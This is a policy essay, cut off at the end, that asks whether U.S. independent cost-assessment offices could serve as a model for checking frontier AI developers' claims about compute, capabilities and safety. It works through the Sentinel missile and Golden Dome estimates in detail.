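# Independent government cost-assessment offices as a model for verifying frontier AI developers' claims

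## What an independent estimate is and which AI claims it might check

An independent assessment office is a public body, outside the program or company it studies, that produces or checks estimates for a decision-maker. Governments set up such offices because the people who know most about a proposed project, and who supply its figures, usually want it to go ahead. The United States has four prominent examples. In the Department of Defense, one office estimates what weapons will cost and another oversees tests of whether they work. The other two, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serve Congress.

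Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also report on their own projects, stating how much computation went into a model, what it can do and whether it is safe enough to release. Outsiders take most of this on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The assessment offices have spent decades checking other organisations' claims about weapons and budgets, and some of their methods may carry over to AI.

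### Why the sponsor's figure comes out low

A weapons program begins with a program estimate, the cost figure from the organisation that wants the project approved. In the Pentagon, the program manager is responsible for this estimate. According to GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), it should cover the project's whole life, through disposal, and it forms the basis of the budget request.

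Approval therefore depends partly on that number. In *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, McNicol (2022) argues that competition for funds is central to why it is so often too low. Each military service's programs compete under a budget ceiling, and a program that looks cheap is easier to fit in. McNicol compared 156 completed programs by the budget climate in which the Pentagon approved their initial plans. Among programs approved between 1965 and 1986, unit cost later grew by an average of 46% for those approved in lean years and 18% for those approved in flush years. For 1987 to 2009, the figures were 37% and 2%. He calls this only a clue, since other things differed too. After he accounted for each program's priority, the oversight rules of its day and the time it spent in each climate, the gap was about 23 percentage points, which narrowly missed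 statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

The sponsor also holds the data. Analysts predict the cost of an aircraft partly from its weight, so an optimistically low weight produces a low estimate. McNicol, who once oversaw reviews of the services' estimates, lists less obvious adjustments, such as assuming a yearly production run larger than future budgets are likely to fund, or counting savings twice. GAO gives the example of a plan that assumes a new system will reuse 80,000 lines of old software when engineers can eventually reuse only 10,000. Such assumptions lower the weapon's estimated cost at the time of decision without changing the weapon, and reviewers often have trouble showing that the lower estimate is wrong.

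The people who gave an estimate may have left long before the program's actual cost is known. The median program in McNicol's data took 13 years from the start of full-scale development to the end of production, and taxpayers pay for the overrun whether or not those people are still there. Contractors also have a motive to underestimate costs. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes companies that bid low to win the work, knowing they can often negotiate the overrun later, when the Pentagon has more invested in the program.

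### Optimism, deception and selection

A low estimate is not necessarily dishonest. Defense Acquisition Magazine describes a "conspiracy of optimism," a bias it considers often unintentional, and GAO likewise describes managers who sincerely believe in their original plans. In one of GAO's cases, two government departments committed money to a weather-satellite program when only one of its 14 critical technologies was mature. Large cost increases followed, partly because key sensors proved hard to develop.

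Other researchers see strategic understatement, where the forecaster knowingly submits a figure that is too low. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects and concluded that lying explained the underestimates better than error did. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, defend that conclusion but also partly blame optimism. In their data, 86% of transport projects cost more than the budget on which officials decided to build, and the average overrun was 28%. They argue that honest mistakes should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. They also cite admissions, including that of a planner who told the researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly lowered the cost figures and raised the passenger numbers for a local politician competing for a federal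 grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts.

The admissions are good evidence. The statistical argument is weaker than it looks, as Eliasson and Fosgerau showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). Let X be a project's true payoff and Y its forecast payoff, and suppose that forecasters are honest and competent, so their errors average out to zero: E(Y − X) = 0. The government then builds the projects whose forecasts exceed some threshold. Projects with forecasts that are too high pass more often than projects with forecasts that are too low, so the average error among the projects built is positive: E(Y − X | built) > 0. These projects therefore disappoint on average even though nobody lied, and a higher threshold makes the disappointment worse. Eliasson and Fosgerau ran simulations on 461 road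 and rail proposals that had competed for places in a Swedish transport plan, and found that realistic levels of honest error could produce a large bias in the forecasts for the chosen projects. They accept that deception also happens, but argue that overruns alone cannot prove it.

McNicol's lean years fit either account. A tight budget gives managers more reason to shade their figures, and it also raises the bar.

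An assessment office can be useful without settling this question. A second team has less reason to be optimistic and no grant to win, and its errors did not help get the project chosen. But by GAO's definition, an independent estimate starts from the same detailed technical information as the program's own. If that information gives the wrong weight for the aircraft, both estimates can repeat the mistake unless the second team is free to challenge it.

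Outside review also doesn't guarantee a realistic decision. David Packard, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, introduced central reviews of weapons programs around 1970, and McNicol finds that average cost growth was 54 to 84 percentage points lower in each later policy period than in the five years before. He detected no further effect from the many later reforms up to 2009. Of the 110 programs approved in years of tight budgets, 36 still saw their costs grow by more than half. Senior officials sometimes accepted an unrealistic plan despite credible evidence against it, because every other way of fitting the program into the budget was also unattractive. Schedules have the same problem. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that in July 2026 GAO examined 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs and blamed persistent delays on "overly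 optimistic time frames".

### Four ways to check a claim

An independent cost estimate, the most ambitious response to a doubtful figure, is a second, complete estimate of the same project by analysts who do not answer to its managers. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has quoted a statutory test of independence, under which the estimating body must be "not under the supervision, direction, or control of the military department" running the program. The work usually needs a large team and can take many months. Analysts then reconcile the two estimates by comparing them line by line to find which assumptions cause the gap. CBO offered a rival figure of this general kind in August 2026. *CBO Estimates $275B Cost for Golden Fleet* (Smith, 2026) reports that CBO put the cost of the Navy's planned nuclear-powered battleships at about $275 billion over 30 years.

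An audit is an outside examination of a body's records, systems and practices against a standard. An auditor can find problems without making a separate estimate of the right answer. When GAO looked at the cost records of contractors cleaning up nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, it found several that forecast a final cost of zero dollars for work originally budgeted at hundreds of millions. An audit can miss a bad forecast, though, if the records behind it are in order.

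Testing the finished product removes the need for a forecast. For example, crews can fire a new missile at realistic targets and count the hits. But by the time there is a product to test, much of the development money has been spent, and the results cover only the conditions the testers thought to try.

Finally, verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true. For example, an inspector can verify a data centre owner's declaration by counting the AI chips there and comparing the total with the declared number. This can be quick and decisive, but it is narrow, because an inspector who has counted the chips correctly still does not know what they were doing.

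Writers on AI do not always distinguish between these terms. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against standards. Separating the two is useful in practice because checking whether a company followed procedures does not establish whether the numbers it published are true.

### The four offices

The Pentagon's cost office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), serves the Secretary of Defense, and *Title 10* of the U.S. Code lets its director take views directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval. CBO gives Congress its own estimates of what bills and programs would cost. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and addresses reports such as its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) to congressional committees. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, led by the Director of Operational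 Test and Evaluation, advises the Secretary of Defense on whether weapons work in realistic conditions and also reports to Congress. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has stopped publishing the office's reports.

CAPE and CBO mainly make rival estimates, GAO mainly audits, and the testing office tests. Much of the writing on AI oversight is about verifying single facts, which is not the main job of any of these offices, so they are an imperfect model to copy in full.

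They also differ in what they are independent of. CAPE, which the U.S. Code makes responsible for reviewing all cost estimates for major programs, is separate from the services that buy the weapons but works for the same Secretary. CBO and GAO are outside the executive branch. In 2023, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a separate team to check CAPE's own work. At least every two years, the team must redo one of CAPE's strategic or operational studies using different assumptions.

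### Three kinds of AI claim

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its new model, and a law imposes duties on any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has a reason to undercount, though it might prefer to give investors a higher number to show that it can compete. Claims about training compute look the easiest of the three kinds to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* singles out computing power because it is physical, measurable and hard to hide at the scale of frontier training.

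A capability claim is a developer's statement about what a model can or cannot do, for example that it can find serious security flaws in a company's software. The developer has a reason to inflate this claim to customers who want their own flaws found, and to play it down to a regulator worried about criminals using the same skill. It may not have to lie to either, since it can report the model's best attempt to the customers and its average attempt to the regulator. Eliasson and Fosgerau's arithmetic also applies here. A company that tries several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest test score will tend to publish a score that is too high, even if every test was fair.

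A safety-readiness claim states that a model's remaining risks are low enough, or its safeguards good enough, for a given use. For example, a developer might state that a model is safe to offer to the public because its safeguards stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Release brings in revenue and delay lets rivals get ahead, so developers have an incentive to overstate readiness. They can also have a reason to understate it, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful. This kind of claim most resembles a program estimate because it is partly a forecast, it comes from the party that wants to proceed, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall later and on other people.

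The developer holds the data in all of these cases. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Outside assessors with confidential access usually get it through private contracts, and the developer can influence what they examine and publish.

The AI case is harder than the weapons case in two respects. A weapons program manager often knows the realistic figure or could find it out, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for the people who built them, because methods for understanding a model's inner workings are still inadequate. GAO also stresses that the quality of an independent estimate depends heavily on good records of past projects. Estimators can compare a new aircraft with plenty of old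 ones, but they have little to compare with a model whose abilities no earlier model had.

So the assessment offices' methods cannot be applied as a set to AI developers' claims. Building a separate estimate of a chip count would be wasteful when an inspector could count the chips, and a chip count cannot show whether a safeguard works. A verifier has to choose which of the four ways of checking fits each claim.

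## The Pentagon's cost office and the Sentinel missile

CAPE also advises the Secretary of Defense on which programs are worth the money, a job that predates its independent cost estimating. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary in 1961, hired economists to compare rival weapons by how much military strength each would add for its cost. Many came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Their studies gave McNamara grounds for overruling generals and admirals, who often resented it. Independent cost estimating began in 1972, soon after Packard introduced his central reviews, when the Pentagon set up a Cost Analysis Improvement Group to give the reviewers a figure from someone other than the program's managers.

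Congress placed both jobs under one director in May 2009, in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. The President appoints the director, and the Senate must confirm the appointment. Section 139a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the director a principal adviser to the Secretary of Defense and other senior officials, and requires the director to give them "independent analysis and advice" on subjects that include costs and "alternative plans, programs, and policies" for buying weapons. Section 3221 also requires the director to ensure that the Pentagon's estimating processes produce "realistic estimates of cost".

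The defense act for fiscal year 2023 extended these duties by requiring CAPE to make independent estimates for certain military construction projects. Later additions to the U.S. Code also require the director to send the defense committees in Congress an annual report and brief them every quarter.

### How analysts build an estimate

An independent estimate starts with an agreed description of what the government is buying. The program office writes the description, which covers details such as the weapon's weight, software size, number of units and schedule. Analysts then set the ground rules, such as how many years of operation to include. Without this shared basis, two teams could price different things and learn little from comparing their totals. CAPE's *DOD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), written for the department's roughly 1,500 government cost analysts, puts these steps before any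 calculation.

Next, the analysts collect contractors' reports of what they spent and how many hours they worked on large programs, and adjust these records to make them comparable. One adjustment, for inflation, can confuse outsiders because the Pentagon publishes costs in two forms. "Then-year" dollars include expected inflation up to the date of each payment, while constant dollars leave it out, so the same program can look much more expensive in then-year dollars.

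The guide names four basic methods. An analyst using analogy might take the cost of an existing radar and add 20% because the new one has 20% more transmitters. The parametric method uses an equation fitted to many past programs, such as cost = a × weight^b. If b is 0.8, a team that understates an aircraft's weight by 20% lowers its estimated cost by about 16%. A build-up, or engineering estimate, adds up the cost of labour and materials for every part, so it needs a detailed design. Once work is under way, analysts can also extrapolate from actual costs. Early in a program they usually have to rely on analogies and equations, both of which are based on past programs.

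Later units of a weapon usually cost less than earlier ones, because workers and managers improve with practice. Estimators describe this with a learning curve, which CAPE calls a cost improvement curve. On a 90% curve, the unit cost falls to 90% of its previous level each time the number built doubles. If the first unit costs C₁, unit n costs C₁ × n^b, where b is the base-2 logarithm of 0.9.

If the first unit costs $100 million, then on a 90% curve unit 64, six doublings later, costs $100 million × 0.9⁶, or about $53 million. On a 95% curve it costs about $74 million, nearly 40% more. All 64 units together cost about $4.0 billion on the 90% curve and $5.1 billion on the 95% curve. That gap is 27%, smaller than the gap for unit 64 because the early units cost about the same on either curve. A manager who wants the lower total only has to argue that costs at this factory will fall a little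 faster than at most, and nobody can prove otherwise before production starts.

Analysts also estimate a range of costs by giving each uncertain input, such as the slope of the curve, a spread of plausible values. A computer then draws thousands of combinations and calculates the total cost of each. If 70% of the totals fall below $5 billion, then $5 billion is the 70th-percentile estimate. The range reflects only the uncertainties that the analysts thought to include, so an assumption that everyone treats as certain does not widen it.

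The two teams then reconcile their figures. In this example they might agree on everything except the slope, which would account for the whole $1.1 billion gap. They could look up the slopes that the same contractor achieved on earlier weapons. If they still disagree, the official in charge of the decision can budget for the program's figure, the independent one or something in between. US law requires that official to consider an independent estimate of the program's full life-cycle cost before approving development or production, but not to adopt it.

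### Sentinel's first estimates

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has stood in silos in the western United States for about 50 years. The Air Force intends to buy 659 missiles and replace the supporting silos, command bunkers and communications. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports that more than 600 Minuteman facilities across five states need replacing.

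In February 2015, the Air Force first estimated that acquiring Sentinel would cost $62.3 billion. Nine months later, the Pentagon's cost team estimated $85 billion to $100 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Critical" Overrun of Sentinel ICBM Program Demands Government Transparency*. The Air Force settled on $85 billion in 2016, so the cost team's estimate raised the official figure by more than a third, but only to the bottom of the team's range.

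In September 2020 the Pentagon approved the start of full-scale development, a decision it calls Milestone B. By then the estimated acquisition cost was $95.8 billion. CAPE put the total life-cycle cost, including decades of operation, at $264 billion, according to *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* (Korda and Knight-Boyle, 2025). These figures are in then-year dollars. Three months after the approval, the Air Force's head of acquisition told reporters that the service had "godlike insight" into the program.

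### What the 2020 estimates missed

The largest mistake concerned the construction work. The Air Force planned to refurbish 450 Minuteman silos and reuse the copper cables that connect them to their command centres. Neither plan worked, because the old silos had asbestos, lead paint and other problems, and the new missile system needed thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Officials later said that in 2020 their knowledge of the ground works had been "insufficient in hindsight to have a high-quality cost estimate". *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024) quotes an Air Force official who attributed "the vast majority" of the cost increase to this part of the program.

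The mistake was expensive because there were so many silos. Suppose the estimate for each silo has a typical error (a standard deviation) of $10 million. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the typical error for all 450 silos is $10 million × √450, or about $212 million. But the silos share a design. If the estimators get that design wrong, every silo's estimate is off in the same direction, and the typical error for the total is $10 million × 450, or $4.5 billion.

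CAPE's analysts probably priced the refurbished silos and old cables too, since an independent estimate starts from the program office's technical description. They also had little experience of this kind of work. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*, Payne, CAPE's acting director and the President's nominee to run it permanently, called its expertise in military construction "nascent" and said its software estimates needed work as well. By most accounts the missile itself, which weapons analysts know best, caused little of the cost growth. An AI assessor could make a similar mistake by accepting a developer's description of how it trained a model and checking only the arithmetic.

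The Air Force had also expected competition to hold down the price. Boeing withdrew in 2019, after its only rival, Northrop Grumman, bought one of the two remaining American makers of large solid rocket motors. Northrop then won the development contract as the sole bidder. Korda and Knight-Boyle argue that the lack of competition contributed to the overrun, though officials put far more weight on the ground works.

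A more basic objection concerns the requirements the Air Force set when it compared its options in 2013 and 2014. It found that a new missile would cost about as much as extending the life of the Minuteman III. But it had required a full-sized missile force until 2075, and the supply of old missiles would run out before then, so the cost of the Minuteman option included a new missile later on. The Federation of American Scientists argues that life extension would have looked cheaper if the comparison had ended in 2050. A second team told to use the Air Force's end date could have estimated every item correctly and still found the costs roughly equal.

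Outsiders had trouble reopening the question. Korda and Knight-Boyle report that lobbyists for the competing contractors helped defeat a 2019 proposal in Congress for an independent study of life extension. The Pentagon later paid the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to study the alternatives. Carnegie's researchers reported in 2022 that they were given too little time and information to assess the Pentagon's position on cost.

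### The Nunn-McCurdy review

On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel would cost 37% more than planned and arrive about two years late. The cost per missile had risen from $118 million to $162 million (Flatoff, 2024, *Sentinel ICBM Exceeds Projected Cost by 37 Percent*). This unit cost is the total acquisition cost divided by the number of missiles, so it includes the silos and cables.

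The Air Force had to report the increase under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a law from the early 1980s. A program is in "significant" breach of the act if its unit cost rises 15% above its current baseline or 30% above its original one. The thresholds for a "critical" breach are 25% and 50%, respectively. The original baseline prevents managers from hiding a large increase by updating the current baseline in small steps.

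A critical breach ends the program unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is essential to national security, that no acceptable alternative would cost less, and that it matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it. The program's management must also be able to control further cost growth. CAPE's director must judge whether the new cost estimate is reasonable. CAPE also helps estimate what the program would cost with and without changes to its requirements, and what the alternatives would cost.

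William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, announced in July 2024 that the Sentinel program would continue at an estimated cost of $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81% above the 2020 baseline. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the figure at $140.9 billion. Without changes the program would have cost about $160 billion, so the Air Force agreed to simplify the launch facilities. Neither total includes the missile's new nuclear warhead, which the government expected to cost another $15.9 billion.

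| Date | Who gave the figure | Then-year dollars | 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Air Force | $62.3 billion | |
| Late 2015 | Pentagon cost team | $85–100 billion | |
| 2016 | Air Force | $85 billion | |
| September 2020 | Pentagon, at Milestone B | $95.8 billion | about $78 billion |
| January 2024 | Air Force, in its breach notice | | about $107 billion |
| July 2024 | Pentagon, after the review | about $202 billion | $140.9 billion |

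The $78 billion and $107 billion in this table are the reported unit costs multiplied by 659 missiles. Liang calculated the $202 billion by converting the July 2024 estimate using the Pentagon's earlier inflation adjustment.

The review found more than twice as much cost growth as the Air Force had reported six months earlier. The reviewers had more time and better information, so the difference doesn't show that the Air Force concealed anything. But the Air Force already knew the program was in trouble when it made its update, and its estimate was still about $34 billion below the review's.

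The decision to continue was harder to check than the cost. CAPE had led a study of "four or five" alternatives, including keeping the Minuteman III until 2070 and moving missiles around on roads. LaPlante said each major alternative either cost more or failed to meet the requirements. Two members of Congress had asked for estimates of shorter extensions, to 2030, 2040 or 2050, but the Pentagon did not consider them. It also did not publish a report on the review, so critics could not see how CAPE had decided that the new estimate was reasonable, or how it had treated its own estimate from 2020.

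### Sentinel in 2026

More than two years after the decision to continue, Sentinel still has no final cost estimate. LaPlante had to withdraw the Milestone B approval, and the Air Force has been reorganising the program to get a new approval. In February 2026, Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* reported that officials said the estimate would arrive at the end of the year. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that it was still not ready in September. On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the new approval was close.

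Parts of the design are also unsettled. The Air Force has decided to build 450 new silos. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that just over a quarter of the sites could be on land the Air Force does not yet own. In 2025 the Air Force had expected to build mostly on its own property.

GAO wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear whether the cost and schedule estimates from the 2024 review were reliable. Engineers were still designing the silo and the launch control centre. Only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature. Programmers had written about 18% of the software code, and that share had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on the requirements. Ground tests had shown problems in several parts of the missile, even though the Air Force considers the missile the most mature part of the program.

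The program's managers are more optimistic. General Dale White, who oversees Sentinel for the Pentagon, said in February that GAO's concerns did "not reflect where we are today". Shortly before he spoke, the Air Force had brought the first test flight forward to 2027 by planning to launch from an above-ground pad. This is an easier test than a launch from a silo, which was originally planned as the first flight and has been postponed to the third quarter of fiscal year 2030.

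The Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, although the commander of US nuclear forces said in 2021 that the missile's life could not be extended. This weakens the original case for Sentinel, but it does not prove that extending the Minuteman III would have been cheaper. GAO warns that the old system will become harder to maintain and that the Air Force must ration parts to keep up its yearly test launches.

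### How accurate independent estimates are

If the $202 billion figure holds, the Air Force's first estimate, from 2015, was about 31% of the eventual acquisition cost, and the cost team's range that year was 42% to 50%. The independent estimate was closer, but a decision-maker who trusted it would still have expected to pay at most half the eventual cost. The comparison is rough and a little unfair to both teams, since they were estimating a system that would reuse the old silos.

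Larger studies also find that official estimates tend to be too low. In *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs*, Arena, Leonard and colleagues at RAND (2006) compared final costs with earlier official estimates, adjusting for changes in the number of units bought. The average program cost 46% more than officials had estimated at the start of full-scale development, and 16% more than they had estimated at the start of production, when they had a working design and some actual costs. The study used the estimates that officials adopted, so it cannot show whether the independent estimates were closer.

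Evidence on whether outside estimates reduce cost growth is also indirect. McNicol found, encouragingly, that cost growth was much lower after Packard introduced central reviews. But the reviews also covered technology, schedules and testing, so his comparison does not isolate the effect of a second cost estimate.

Another problem with using cost growth to measure success is that it depends on the original estimate. If a missile ends up costing $140 million, its cost has grown by 40% from a program estimate of $100 million, but by only 12% from an independent estimate of $125 million. Taxpayers pay the same amount in both cases. A more realistic baseline helps the Pentagon plan its budget, but it saves money only if someone changes the program as a result, for example by canceling the missile, buying fewer or choosing a simpler design.

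By that standard, Sentinel's record is mixed. The cost team's range in 2015 led the Air Force to raise its estimate, and the 2024 review led to a simpler design that should save about $19 billion if the new estimate proves reliable. Neither stopped the program, although stopping it may not have been the right decision. CAPE can estimate a missile's cost for the Secretary, but the value of keeping nuclear missiles on land is a separate and partly political judgement.

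### Whether CAPE exceeds its mission

CAPE's critics accuse it of trying to make such judgements itself. Payne acknowledged to the Senate Armed Services Committee that people had "often" seen the office as exceeding its mission, and that it had come under heavy scrutiny as a result. He promised to focus on its legal duties and repeatedly described CAPE as an advisory body that does not make policy or decisions.

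The law doesn't draw a clear line here. It requires CAPE to assess alternatives to existing plans, and an analyst doing this properly will sometimes conclude that a military service should spend its money on something else. The service may well regard this as interference. Some of the complaints about CAPE probably come from people whose programs it criticised.

The more serious concern is that the two jobs can conflict, because an office that recommends cutting a program may lose credibility as an impartial judge of its cost. CAPE also helps prepare the President's budget, and the committee asked Payne how he would balance that work with independent advice. He replied that analysis was one of several things leaders weigh, and that he would keep producing it independently. But budget work had taken more of his time than anything else since January 2025.

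The office also depends on people with reasons to limit its work. Payne said CAPE had enough staff for its existing duties but that its computer systems were "antiquated". He also wanted to reduce the cost reporting the Pentagon requires from companies, so that more newcomers would bid for contracts. That may bring in useful competitors, but it would also leave analysts with less of the historical data their estimates depend on, especially for the newest kinds of technology.

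### The team that should check CAPE

Congress ordered a team called the Program Evaluation Competitive Analysis Cell to check CAPE's work. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2024, the team must examine CAPE's methods, assumptions and data, and be independent of CAPE's director.

The same law also ordered a trial of alternative ways to evaluate programs, due to begin by May 2024 and run until September 30, 2028. Asked about the trial, Payne promised to engage with Congress but did not say whether it had started. The law also required an Analysis Working Group, with members from CAPE, the military staff and other parts of the Pentagon, to improve analysis across the department. Payne said that this group had met weekly, though a government shutdown had interrupted most of its work.

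As of September 2025, more than a year and a half after the law passed, Congress had received no notice that the Pentagon had created the cell. Payne agreed that the cell should not report to CAPE's director and said it needed people with technical and military experience. He promised to give it full access to CAPE's work.

Even a fully staffed cell might not have caught the mistake about the silos. Its legal task is to review CAPE's strategic and operational studies, such as comparisons of military forces, which are separate from CAPE's cost estimates. Payne suggested that the cell could also begin with one of CAPE's recent independent cost assessments. To find an error like Sentinel's, its members would have to question the program description as well as the calculations, and probably send an engineer to inspect a silo.

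## The Congressional Budget Office and Golden Dome

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress and depends on the executive branch for much of its data, whereas CAPE has access to information inside the Pentagon's programs. In 2026, CBO estimated the cost of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, without seeing the design.

### Why Congress wanted its own figures

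Before CBO existed, Congress relied heavily on the President's staff for estimates of what his proposals would cost. Congress created the office in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over money that it had approved and he refused to spend. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the office's work as an alternative to information from the White House budget office and other executive agencies.

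The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, after hearing from the budget committees of both chambers. By law, they must disregard the candidates' party. Either chamber can dismiss the director by passing a resolution, so the office's independence depends partly on custom. The director hires the staff of about 270, most of whom are economists or policy analysts.

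CBO has a broad legal right to data. The Budget Act requires executive departments to supply any available material that the director considers necessary, unless disclosing it would break the law. But the act gives CBO no way to force a department to comply, whereas GAO has some power to enforce its requests.

CBO publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year and explains the basis of each. It also posts data and some of its computer code, and regularly compares its past projections with actual outcomes. Members of Congress who request a report receive it only 24 hours before the public. If they withdraw the request when the work is nearly finished, CBO still plans to publish the report, which makes it hard to suppress unwelcome findings.

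CBO makes no policy recommendations. It estimates the cost of a bill as written, without guessing what Congress intended or how Congress might later change the text. It took a similar approach to Golden Dome, for which the only detailed public text was the President's order.

### From $175 billion to $1.2 trillion

In January 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a national defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. He specifically asked for space-based interceptors. These are armed satellites that would hit a missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning.

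CBO's first figures, in May 2025, covered only the interceptors. The office recalculated the costs of three designs from studies published in 2004 and 2012, assuming cheaper rocket launches. According to the Arms Control Association, the results ranged from $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Those designs could stop only one or two missiles at a time. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reported CBO's warning that a system meant to do more would probably cost much more.

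Two weeks later, Trump said the whole shield would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) recounts. General Michael Guetlein, whom Trump put in charge, later raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years, saying he needed the extra money to speed up several space systems.

On May 12, 2026, CBO published an estimate that Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Senator Jeff Merkley, who had requested the estimate, called the project a "massive giveaway to defense contractors", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO does not choose its requests, and a critic of a program has an obvious reason to ask what it would cost to build everything the President ordered.

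### Inside the estimate

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) states that the long-term cost of the Pentagon's actual plan was impossible to estimate because the Pentagon had not released which systems it would deploy or how many of each. CBO's analysts therefore designed a "notional" shield, a plausible one made up for the estimate. They included the kinds of defences Trump had ordered and chose how large an attack the shield should handle.

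David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security work, said the analysts had in mind a system to counter a fairly large attack from North Korea or a modest one from Russia or China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* reports that CBO considered this a middle ground between smaller and larger designs. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm it.

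Most of the money goes to the space-based interceptors. To reach a missile within the three to five minutes that its engines burn, an interceptor has to start from an orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up. Satellites that low cannot stay over one country, so most are out of range when a missile takes off. To have 20 interceptors within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, CBO's design needs 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one within reach.

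Air resistance at that height also drags the satellites down, so each lasts about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years therefore takes roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's assumption that launches would cost $500 per kilogram, less than they typically do today. At that price, launches make up less than 5% of the interceptors' cost, so even free launches would save less than $40 billion.

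The other layers mostly use missiles and radars that exist or are in development. New Space Economy, a blog, gives CBO's breakdown in 2026 dollars:

| Part of the notional system | To develop and buy | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 space-based interceptors | $723 billion | $743 billion |
| 3 sites for long-range interceptors | $30 billion | $46 billion |
| 4 sites for medium-range interceptors | $16 billion | $29 billion |
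| 35 regional defence sectors | $93 billion | $187 billion |
| Satellites that track missiles | $69 billion | $90 billion |
| General research and testing | $92 billion | $92 billion |

These add up to $1,187 billion. CBO's exact total is $1,191 billion, which also includes defences for some existing sites.

Other analysts have reached very different totals by choosing different designs. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion in 2025. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an expansive version. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) built a model that sizes the interceptor fleet separately for different adversaries, which usefully shows how the cost depends on the threat.

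### Splitting the gap

CBO's total is about $1,006 billion higher than Guetlein's. The two estimates may differ in which systems they count, the period they cover, and the prices they use for the same items. A reconciliation would normally separate these differences line by line, but the Pentagon has not published its line items. A rough calculation is still possible using CBO's figures.

If the Pentagon's plan contains no space-based interceptors, removing them from CBO's system eliminates $743 billion, or 74% of the gap, and leaves $448 billion. Shortening the period from 20 years to ten saves about $72 billion in operating costs for the other layers. It saves another $81 billion if the spending CBO projects for tracking satellites and general research is spread evenly over time. The remaining system costs about $295 billion, still $110 billion more than Guetlein's figure.

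Adjusting for the time horizon first changes each factor's share of the gap. In its first ten years, the full system would need about 15,600 interceptor satellites, half of them replacements. The satellites would cost $343 billion, plus $10 billion to operate. Most of the interceptors' cost falls outside the first decade of either calculation, so shortening the period accounts for more than half of the gap and the interceptors for only about a third.

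| Cause of the gap | Remove interceptors first | Shorten the period first |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based interceptors | $743 billion | $353 billion |
| 20 years instead of ten | $153 billion | $543 billion |
| Unexplained | $110 billion | $110 billion |

There is no single correct share for the interceptors, because their cost depends on how many years of replacements one counts and because the two causes overlap by about $390 billion.

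Lower prices can account for some or all of the last $110 billion, but the Pentagon may also plan fewer ground sites or pay for some missiles from other budgets. If its plan does include all of CBO's interceptors, lower prices have to account for much more than that. The whole notional system would cost about $650 billion over ten years on these assumptions, so Guetlein would have to buy it for roughly 70% less than CBO expects.

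### The program director's reply

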